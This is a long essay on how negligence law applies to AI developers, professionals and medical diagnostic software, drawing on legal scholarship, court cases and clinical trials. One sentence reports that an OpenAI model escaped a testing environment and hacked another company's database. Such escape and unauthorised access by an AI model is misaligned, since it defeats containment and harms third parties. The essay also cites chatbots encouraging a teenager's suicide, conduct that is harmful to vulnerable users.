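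The drawback is that the people who suffer the $40 million in harm would get nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, sides with the victims in a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Because it covers only catastrophes, a state could adopt it and still leave ordinary injuries to negligence law.

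*Products liability*, which covers injuries from defective products, is the second alternative to negligence. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Even if it is, products liability generally applies to things a company has sold or distributed, and a model can do damage without being sold. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and hacked another company's database. Thieves might also steal a model from a developer with poor security. Negligence covers both situations because the duty to take care doesn't depend on a sale.

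The third rival, *vicarious liability*, makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. Some scholars would extend it to developers and their AI agents. Ramakrishnan thinks this creates serious conceptual difficulties for foundation models. English law currently rules this out because, as the taskforce points out, AI is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is vicariously liable.

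### How he would extend the duty of care

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law has two serious gaps. The first is that American negligence law requires care against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. For example, he expects a negligence claim to fail if a carelessly designed AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or if a chatbot engages a child in sexual conversation and causes severe distress, because neither victim has a physical injury.

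Ramakrishnan would have courts borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does things that would be illegal if a person did them. For an agent that makes sales, a court would ask whether its conduct would have been fraud by a human seller, and then whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent it. Courts could draw on centuries of work defining fraud. But fraud depends on what the speaker knew or believed, and a court would have to decide what this means for software. As an alternative, Ramakrishnan suggests a duty based on society's clear expectations of safe behaviour, which would avoid that problem but give developers less precise guidance.

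The second gap is in proving breach. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family should not have to reconstruct the developer's training process to have their case heard. He proposes a *behavioural malfunction doctrine*, under which a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

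Much then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several possible tests: conduct that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, conduct that violates clear social expectations, or conduct that contradicts the developer's own intentions for the model. On its own, the last test would reward developers for keeping their intentions vague, so he also includes intentions that a careful developer would have had.

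These proposals are modest by the standards of legal scholarship, but they would still change the law. The case for flexibility therefore comes in two versions. The taskforce mostly claims that existing principles already cover AI, while Ramakrishnan claims that judges could extend them to AI with some deliberate changes. His claim is easier to defend as applied to developers, but it depends on judges being willing to make those changes.

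Ramakrishnan also does not think that liability is enough. A developer that looks for dangerous behaviour in its model may create evidence for a future plaintiff, much as the head of anaesthesiology did when he requested capnographs for his hospital. Fear of liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, at a time when the public relies on them to do both. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is "urgently required", with government bodies or credible independent experts overseeing how developers investigate and reduce risks. Negligence law would remain a backstop in case the regulators were incompetent or too close to the industry.

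### The American Law Institute's project

American judges may eventually get guidance of their own from the American Law Institute, whose council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. Ramakrishnan and New York University's Mark Geistfeld lead the drafting as the project's reporters. The other participants include judges, professors, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

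The institute chose to write principles because, in Geistfeld's words, there is "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated", as quoted in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project starts from existing common-law doctrines and focuses on bodily injury and property damage. The fraud and distress cases that Ramakrishnan uses to justify a wider duty are therefore outside its main scope, which the institute may broaden later.

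The project was still being drafted in 2026, so courts do not yet have a finished text to cite. The institute scheduled a June 26 meeting of advisers and members to discuss a draft, and it shares drafts only with members and project participants.

### Errors that are hard to foresee

Critics of this approach doubt that a test based on foreseeable harm can work for systems that surprise even their makers. The taskforce's drafters partly agree. Mandagere reports their view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers is particularly concerned about errors without obvious human fault, such as those caused by flaws in training data.

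The usual reply is that a court can look at decisions made before the error. It can ask what data the developer used, how it tested the system, and whether using AI for the task was reasonable. For example, a lawyer cannot predict which citations a chatbot will invent, but knows that it may invent some and can check them all.

The drafters also reply to the argument that the AI's own "decision" breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. They compare AI to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually remains responsible for what happens, even if the child acts deliberately. The association had warned that if courts treated newly learned behaviour as breaking that link, injured people could be left with nobody to sue. The analogy supports the association's position, but no English court has yet adopted it for AI.

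These replies work for professionals and for developers of narrow applications, whose tools tend to fail in known ways. They are much weaker for general-purpose models, which people use in ways the developer never tested. The drafters seem unsure how greater autonomy affects liability. Pinsent Masons reports that they think a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But A&O Shearman reports that they also admit courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless the law develops further.

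This objection is more damaging to negligence as a way of compensating victims than as a source of safety rules, because no rule about reasonable care would have shown anyone how to prevent an error that nobody could have foreseen. But if the developer would have foreseen the error by investigating properly, a court can treat the failure to investigate as the breach.

### Opaque systems and missing evidence

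According to the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which The ALI Adviser reproduces, many legal scholars have concluded that the opacity of AI will usually make negligence infeasible to prove, and they favour strict liability for commercial distributors. The paper argues that strict liability would make it much more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance.

The software's opacity is a smaller obstacle in a claim against a professional. The patient or client needs to know only that the professional should have caught the software's mistake, not why the software made it. Files and emails may show whether anyone checked the output.

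Claims against developers are harder, and the taskforce relies on several existing doctrines to address this. If the defendant should have kept records but didn't, a court can view the claimant's evidence more favourably and the defendant's more critically. Experts can also rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the outcome changes. Where science cannot establish the cause, a court might follow *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. Any of several exposures might have caused the cancer in that case, and the House of Lords held that it was enough that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. The final statement adds a doctrine for cases in which several wrongdoers each contributed to the harm.

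These doctrines help a lot in theory, but each has limits. Experiments require access to the version of the system that caused the harm, and the developer may have changed the system since. English courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, as A&O Shearman notes, so it may not help a business that lost money.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers makes a more practical objection. It imagines a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but not the software, and needs evidence before a lawsuit begins. The manufacturer may blame the AI chip's supplier, which may be abroad. Because nobody knows how courts will treat the gaps in the evidence, taking such a case is a large risk for a law firm, and many injured people may not find a lawyer.

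This objection succeeds against the taskforce's position. The taskforce shows that a judge could find for the victim, but that helps only victims who can afford to take a case to court. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is a better answer because it addresses the cost of proof. He expects that victims of flagrant misbehaviour could usually find enough evidence of negligence without it, and worries more that the expense would lower their settlements or deter them from suing. But his doctrine would do little for someone harmed by a subtle error, such as failing to spot a tumour that a careful radiologist might also have missed.

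### Thin case law

Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as Vos acknowledges in the statement's foreword. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, a response to the January draft, argues that significant questions will remain until English judges decide particular cases. According to DAC Beachcroft, the taskforce replies by distinguishing perceived from actual uncertainty. Lawyers may never have seen a case about a particular AI tool, but they know the principles a judge would apply to it.

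This view is mostly right for professionals. A solicitor clearly owes a duty to a client, and *Bolam* clearly governs a radiologist's work. The uncertainty is about what competent colleagues would do, and professional bodies can reduce it by publishing guidance without waiting for a lawsuit.

The reply fails for developers of general-purpose models because the principles are unsettled. It is unclear when these developers owe a duty to strangers, whether they are liable for misuse, and whether judges will accept extensions like Ramakrishnan's. The drafters compare a developer whose model is misused to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes but usually isn't liable for them. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife.

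American courts are slowly beginning to face these questions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. OpenAI responds that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a similar case in Florida, a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims in 2025. By January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury will decide whether they took reasonable care.

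## The view that the law will require AI and weaken human judgment

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau warn that a legal duty to use good software could eventually make diagnosis worse. They agree with lawyers who trust existing negligence law that American courts will impose this duty, but those lawyers usually think it would benefit patients.

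The argument concerns machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples, such as scans that radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". On this view, once the software outperforms doctors, courts will treat failing to use it as a breach of the standard of care. Hospitals will then have to pay for both the software and the doctors who check it, so they will save money by employing fewer doctors. Fewer people will learn to read scans, so fewer will be able to label examples for the next generation of software or notice when the current one goes wrong.

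### Why they expect a legal duty

Froomkin and colleagues assume a system that misses fewer tumours or raises fewer false alarms than doctors, and does no worse on the other measure. A hospital that didn't use it would need a good excuse. In states where doctors can still rely on custom, the pressure to use it would come only after most of the specialty had adopted it.

They point to how quickly X-rays became a legal requirement. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat a failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, because witnesses said doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a negligence claim.

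Electronic fetal monitoring is a more troubling precedent. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts against doctors continued, and American hospitals still use the monitors in about 85% of births. If courts can keep a device in use after it fails to deliver the expected benefits, they could presumably do the same with software that has stopped improving.

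Most new medical technology gives a cautious doctor reasons to wait, but few of them apply to software that reads scans. A new operation takes training, and a patient who does badly can blame the lack of it. An implant may fail years later, and a small hospital may not be able to afford a new scanner. A clinic using the software can send an existing scan to a computer elsewhere and receive a diagnosis, without new equipment or a new procedure for the patient. Froomkin and colleagues expect developers to face high initial costs but low costs for each extra scan. A rural clinic would then find it hard to plead a lack of local resources, an excuse the American restatement still allows.

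That makes adoption easier, but it is still difficult. The paper itself describes how a University of Texas cancer centre abandoned a project with IBM's Watson, partly because the system was incompatible with the hospital's records. Software can also perform worse on images from a hospital whose procedures differ from those used to produce its training data.

### How doctors would drop out

Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to keep the same number of doctors at first and have them check the software's work. Insurers would then look for savings, and each remaining doctor would have to check more cases. The checks would become less careful, but the doctor would still be liable for any error they missed.

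Doctors would also hesitate to overrule the software, because if the patient did badly, the patient's lawyer could point to the software's better record. Eventually insurers and hospitals might stop asking doctors to check at all. The paper accepts that cost-cutting could produce the same result without any lawsuits, so a decline in human review would not by itself show that negligence law had caused it.

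The shortage of skilled doctors would matter when equipment changed. If a new scanner produced sharper images, a radiologist could probably read them immediately, but software trained on the old images would need a large new set labeled by experts. The old software could supply the labels instead if enough patients had both kinds of scan. Taking both images is simple for photographs of skin, but with CT scans it would expose many people to extra radiation.

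The problem would be worse if software also chose treatments. If it always recommended a drug for a particular cancer, nobody would learn whether radiotherapy worked better. Froomkin and colleagues call this part of their argument the "most speculative". They claim only that the software might stop improving and that people might not be able to tell, not that it must deteriorate.

### The rule they propose

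Their preferred solution is to define the standard of care as machine learning plus meaningful review by a doctor. Either a court or a legislature could adopt this rule. A doctor who overruled the software would have to show that the decision was reasonable, but would not automatically be in breach.

They consider several alternatives. Excusing doctors from any duty to use the software would deprive patients of better diagnoses. Protecting doctors who overrule it, unless they are grossly negligent, would probably encourage them to overrule it wrongly too often. A tax on the software could pay for a small corps of radiologists to audit it and label new data. They see some appeal in this, but doubt that anyone could work out how large the corps should be.

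They admit that their rule is expensive, because it gives up the savings from employing fewer doctors, and some patients might be unable to afford care that requires both a doctor and AI. "Meaningful" review is also vague, and they would leave courts to define it case by case.

### Whether AI reads images better

The best current test of the argument's starting point is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists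 spot suspicious areas.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These results concern cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, mostly before the next round. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

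That difference could easily be due to chance. But the study was designed to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

These results support the assumption that software can help find more tumours without raising more false alarms. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is evidence for combining AI with human review rather than for replacing the radiologist. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

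Evidence from other tasks suggests that a doctor may sometimes add little. Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which software, with no specialist checking the images, detected 87.2% of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. US regulators approved the system in 2018. In a separate trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Written cases are much simpler than real patients, but the physicians did not get the full benefit of the model.

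Software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy has a more mixed record. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covered 17,604 colonoscopies, found a much smaller gain, with rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, and no improvement in the detection of advanced adenomas. So whether better tools exist depends on the task, and a court would have to judge each tool separately.

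### Whether liability is pushing hospitals towards AI

Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried a colonoscopy tool for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against such tools, because their effect on cancer and deaths was too uncertain. A hospital that doesn't use one therefore has a good defence for now.

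A mammography claim might be stronger, because the evidence is better and the UK taskforce already treats failing to use a highly effective tumour detector as possible negligence. But Berz argues that better accuracy alone would not create a duty. So, despite historical precedents, it is still only a forecast that better software will become a legal requirement.

The claim that hospitals will find it legally safer to rely on AI is also a forecast, and a weaker one. Using AI carries its own legal risks. Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. Doctors might also respond to an ambiguous AI result by ordering more tests, which would increase human involvement, though Sánchez notes that nobody has tested this. A doctor's legal risk in overruling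 AI depends partly on how jurors react, which researchers have studied with mock juries.

Hospitals have a simpler reason to adopt AI for mammography: it saves work. Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, said it could ease "the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads" and free them for other tasks, according to the health-care publication AJMC. Her comment suggests that radiologists' time is in short supply.

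Froomkin and colleagues had mixed evidence on future demand for radiology as a specialty. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of being displaced by AI discouraged many students from choosing it. Yet in the 2017–2018 American residency match, diagnostic radiology attracted its highest share of applicants since 2010. They also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and wanted medical schools to stop training them. About five years later, radiologists still read every scan in the MASAI trial.

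### Whether doctors lose their skills

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou summarises, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards.

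A fall of six percentage points in a few months is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. But they did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other differences may explain some of the fall. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas doctors find. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change.

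A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
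|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Some of them performed very few procedures afterwards, and one performed only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in skill.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to address the concern of Froomkin and colleagues, who worry about hospitals that never stop. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, however, unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

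Scientific American reports that Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and Norwegian studies, thinks skill loss needs more research and has no established remedy yet. Some evidence makes skill loss a credible risk, but nobody has shown that it is permanent or that it spreads across a profession.

These studies also provide little evidence about doctors who never learn to work without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. Froomkin and colleagues fear a generation of doctors with hardly any practice working without AI, which is much harder to study in advance.

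### Whether errors become harder to notice

Doctors who have kept their skills can still miss an AI's errors. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. In another study, ten British readers working alone detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they had AI support.

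Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would see in practice, and in the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers overall than those without it. But the experiments show that a doctor's oversight is a weak safeguard if the doctor tends to agree with the AI. As Sánchez points out, a hospital can satisfy a rule requiring human oversight by having someone countersign a recommendation without examining it.

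Some errors are also invisible to a careful doctor. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily tell how the model performed overall.

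This supports the worry about hidden errors but weakens the case for the proposed remedy, a general requirement for human review. An audit revealed the sepsis model's failure rate, which a doctor reviewing each case would not have done. The corps of expert auditors that Froomkin and colleagues considered might therefore catch more of these failures than such a requirement would.

The predicted shortage of training data assumes that software will keep needing many labels from doctors. Developers could instead use patients' later outcomes, although Froomkin and colleagues object that collecting these is laborious and can take years. The MASAI researchers tracked women's later diagnoses, so a national screening programme can collect such data, but it would be harder in the fragmented American system.

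### The cost of refusing a better tool

The obvious objection to Froomkin and colleagues is that delaying AI also harms patients. At the detection rates in the MASAI trial, a programme screening 100,000 women would find about 140 more cancers with AI. Some of those women would probably live longer as a result, though the trial cannot show how many. Compared with that benefit, a possible shortage of training data decades from now is a poor reason to withhold the tool.

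But Froomkin and colleagues do not want to withhold the software. For the same reason, they reject a general exemption from the duty to use AI, and their rule would give patients both the software and a doctor. The MASAI trial suggests that this could cost less than they feared, since radiologists read every scan and still did 44% less reading. But that saving came mostly from dropping the second radiologist, and American clinics would save much less because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

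Courts could also require human review without a special rule, as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose a review costs $20 per scan and, in every 10,000 scans, catches one cancer that the software missed, so each catch costs $200,000. If a missed cancer causes an average loss of $400,000, skipping the review is negligent under the Hand formula. If the software then improves until the reviewer catches only one cancer in every 50,000 scans, each catch costs $1 million and skipping the review is no longer negligent.

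A patient injured after that point would also struggle to prove that a reviewer would have caught the error. It would not help the claim to show that review keeps doctors skilled or produces labels for future software, because losing those benefits did not cause this patient's injury. Ordinary negligence law would therefore tend to stop requiring human review at the stage when Froomkin and colleagues most want to keep it. Preserving it for future patients would take a deliberate rule, which a legislature could justify more easily than a court deciding one patient's claim.

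## The view that better accuracy alone creates no duty

Berz, who teaches law at Oxford, thinks that, at least in England, a diagnostic tool's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it or follow its recommendations. In her view, that duty arises only if a regulator has approved the tool, a respected institution has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge when to trust it. Froomkin and colleagues, by contrast, assume that courts will require diagnostic software once it outperforms doctors.

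If she is right, the de facto rules for medical AI will come mainly from the bodies that write clinical guidelines, and judges will mostly enforce those rules. Her argument covers software that finds patterns in medical data such as scans, but not chatbots or other generative systems.

### Conditions for using AI at all

Berz first sets out when a doctor may use AI, because a court can hardly blame a doctor for not using it when using it would have been careless. The tool must have regulatory approval, which a CE or UKCA mark indicates. Most diagnostic AI falls into risk classes that require review by an outside body. If a doctor uses an unapproved tool, the patient has strong evidence of a breach of duty.

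The patient must also give informed consent. Berz thinks patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment or makes up for a lack of expertise. The doctor does not have to explain how the software works, just as nobody expects a patient to understand how a drug works.

Meeting these conditions makes the tool lawful to use, but adopting it still takes work. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them legally necessary, and a hospital also has to train staff and fit the tool into its routines. A court weighing the burden of a precaution should count this work as well as the price of the software.

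### What an average leaves out

Berz argues that even if a trial shows a tool finds more cancers than the average radiologist, a doctor deciding whether to use it still doesn't know how often it will be wrong on local patients, who may differ from the people whose scans trained it. It is also unclear whether the tool is better than that particular doctor, since radiologists vary in skill. A patient who sues would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for that patient and that doctor, and Berz thinks few could.

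Berz draws support from cases about causation. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), the claimants blamed contraceptive pills for cardiovascular injuries that could have had several causes, and the court considered whether the pills had doubled the risk. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, an earlier and shorter version of her argument, points out that a statistical link may be a coincidence or reflect some other factor. Judges have therefore wanted something beyond statistics, such as a plausible biological explanation.

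The analogy is weaker than it looks because the courts in those cases had to work out what had caused an injury that had already happened. Whether a doctor took reasonable care depends on what was knowable before anyone read the scan, and at that stage the tool's average accuracy is often the best evidence available. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs based on average results. Whether the tool would have caught this patient's tumour matters to causation, which the patient has to prove anyway.

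Differences in skill don't excuse every doctor who declines an AI tool either. An excellent radiologist may reasonably decline a tool that would add little, but a mediocre one can't use that excuse, because the standard of care is objective and the tool would probably help the mediocre radiologist's patients most.

Berz's point about local patients is much stronger, because a tool can be well worth using on average but not worth using in a particular clinic.

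### A second reader, with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. An AI second reader, which checks each scan after the radiologist, costs $20 a scan. In every 1,000 scans it prevents one missed cancer, and each missed cancer causes a loss of $500,000, so the benefit is $500 a scan. It also raises 50 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Each costs $2,000 in further tests, which adds $100 a scan and brings the total burden to $120:

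$$0.001 \times 500{,}000 = 500 \quad > \quad 20 + 0.05 \times 2{,}000 = 120$$

Under the Hand formula, a hospital that goes without the tool is negligent. But suppose one hospital's patients differ from those in the trial, and the tool prevents only 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 scans there. The benefit falls to $100, less than the burden, so that hospital may reasonably do without the tool. The break-even point is 0.24 missed cancers prevented per 1,000 scans.

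Often the hospital won't know which figure applies. If the benefit is either $500 or $100 a scan, the expected benefit exceeds $120 if the chance of the higher figure is above 5%, and a hospital in that position should use the tool despite its uncertainty. Berz therefore goes too far in arguing that such uncertainty stalls the calculation because "the law cannot mandate what cannot be meaningfully evaluated".

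The answer changes if the tool might do harm. Radiologists may look less carefully when they expect software to catch their mistakes. Suppose that, in the bad outcome, the tool leads to one extra missed cancer per 1,000 scans, a loss of $500 a scan. The hospital would then need to be more than 62% confident in the good outcome before the expected benefit exceeded the burden. So not knowing which outcome will occur is a good excuse mainly when the tool could make patients worse off.

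### Patients for whom the tool works less well

A real case in England resembles the hospital with different patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS, assessed how 14 AI products that check chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer would perform on people referred by their family doctors. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that its original review found no accuracy studies in that group, and a wider search found one. Most of the other studies had mixed or unclear groups of patients.

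Hospital inpatients and emergency patients are more likely to have cancer, and to have it at an advanced stage that is easier to see, so the committee concluded that the published accuracy figures probably wouldn't carry over to family doctors' patients. It also worried that the software might reject poor-quality images, which are more common in people with scoliosis or severe obesity. The committee recommended using the products only in research.

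An average can also hide differences between patients at one hospital. In the invented example, suppose the tool prevents 1.2 missed cancers per 1,000 scans for 80% of patients and 0.2 for the rest. The average is still 1 per 1,000, but for a fifth of the patients the tool costs more than it saves. Berz objects to relying on aggregate accuracy largely for this reason. Racial minorities and people with rare conditions are often underrepresented in training data, and they could be misdiagnosed more often even as overall accuracy improves.

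A doctor who doesn't use the tool on a patient for whom it works poorly has a good defence to a negligence claim. If the hospital knows that the tool is less reliable for a certain group, a patient in that group may be entitled to be told, because *Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose material risks. Berz thinks the position may be different if nobody has tested the tool on that group and no shortfall is known.

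That distinction alone would reward hospitals for not testing, but she also says that relying on a tool for a group it hasn't been validated on could be negligent. A hospital that avoids testing might therefore escape the duty to warn and still be liable for the misdiagnosis.

### When endorsement becomes a duty

Regulatory approval mainly concerns safety and technical compliance. NICE endorsement also means the tool has met standards for clinical effectiveness and value for money. Berz treats this endorsement as evidence, under the *Bolam* test, of what a responsible body of doctors would accept.

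She would combine that endorsement with what she calls *pre-deployment transparency*. Before adopting a tool, doctors should be able to find out what it is for, which data its developers used to train and test it, and where it performs poorly. Once NICE recommends a tool and doctors have this information, the default is that they use it, and a doctor who doesn't has to explain why.

A doctor would have a good enough explanation for not using the tool if, for example, it was unavailable, the patient refused it, or the case fell outside what its developers designed it for. A doctor who distrusts the tool needs evidence, such as a bias in its training data or a mismatch with local patients, rather than general unease or a few bad experiences.

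This leaves room for judgment, as NICE's own guidance does. NICE expects professionals to take its recommendations fully into account but leaves them responsible for decisions about each patient. Berz also expects customary practice to eventually replace formal endorsement as the basis for the standard of care. Once most competent doctors routinely use a tool, courts can apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho* in the usual way.

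Whether an endorsement creates a duty depends largely on what it recommends. In October 2026, NICE backed temporary use of five AI tools that help detect prostate cancer on MRI scans while researchers gather more evidence, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) gives the wording as "can be used". A hospital without the tools has not departed from any recommendation, so for now the endorsement permits their use without requiring it.

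In February 2026, NICE announced a stronger form of endorsement, under which the NHS will pay for a small selection of technologies and make them available everywhere, as it does for medicines. AI tools for detecting prostate and breast cancer are among the first candidates. If one is approved, a hospital will find it hard to argue that the tool was unavailable or too expensive.

### Following or overruling an output

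A doctor who has a tool must still decide how far to trust it. Berz's second kind of transparency, *post-deployment interpretability*, requires that the doctor be able to understand, in medical terms, why the software made a particular recommendation. Berz thinks a recommendation that nobody can question can hardly create a duty to comply.

A bare score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" does not meet this standard. Berz would have the display show how uncertain the estimate is and which features drove the score, such as a lesion's size and growth rate. It should also warn the doctor if the patient is unlike the people in the training data. For scans, a *saliency map* can highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

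She gives an example of how a number alone can mislead. Suppose 1% of women who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without. A woman with a positive result therefore has only about a 9% chance of cancer, though a doctor might assume it's closer to 90%.

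A doctor who follows a bad recommendation isn't automatically negligent. In another of Berz's examples, a doctor stops investigating after an AI tool fails to flag a brain tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool and the doctor used it as intended, the doctor probably acted reasonably. That conclusion is weaker if the patient's history or test results suggested a tumour, or if the map highlighted a region that didn't fit the diagnosis. When a mistake could be fatal and the software gives no visible reason for its result, the doctor may need to order conventional tests.

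If the doctor and the software disagree, Berz suggests asking a second doctor, particularly in emergencies and cancer care. A second opinion is expensive, so a hospital might reserve it for high-stakes cases or those in which the software reports low confidence. The doctor can also tell the patient about the disagreement, but shouldn't leave the patient to decide which is right. For recurring disputes, hospitals could set up standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists.

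The doctor should then record what the software recommended and why they accepted, modified or rejected it. Sánchez reports similar advice, which adds that "the system recommended it" should not count as a reason. Such notes would also let a hospital see how often its doctors depart from the software's recommendations. Record-keeping would be the easiest part of Berz's framework to turn into a working rule, because a hospital could add it to its procedures immediately.

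### What courts may infer from missing records

Records also matter because the patient has to prove the case. Berz doubts that courts will often infer negligence from an AI error alone, since even a well-tested tool makes some mistakes.

Berz relies instead on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010). An employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels on its boats, then argued that the noise was not excessive. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically, because the employer had made the noise hard to prove. Berz would extend this to a hospital that fails to keep an AI tool's outputs or any note of how its doctors used them. The inference is strongest if the hospital had a duty to keep the records and that duty exists to protect people like the claimant.

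The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems automatically generate for at least six months. A patient may not discover a missed tumour for years, so a hospital could comply with the Act and still delete the log before the patient has any reason to sue.

English courts have been cautious with this principle. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a man with a spinal injury argued that an out-of-hours doctor's negligence had delayed his admission to hospital, so nobody had made the hourly observations that would have shown his condition getting worse. The judge refused to infer that it had got worse, because the doctor himself had no duty to make those observations, the patient could have called other doctors as witnesses, and the remaining evidence suggested that it had not. The judge added that *Keefe* affects how much weight evidence carries but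 does not reverse the burden of proof. Berz cites *Shawe-Lincoln* as a warning to defendants, but the patient lost on this point.

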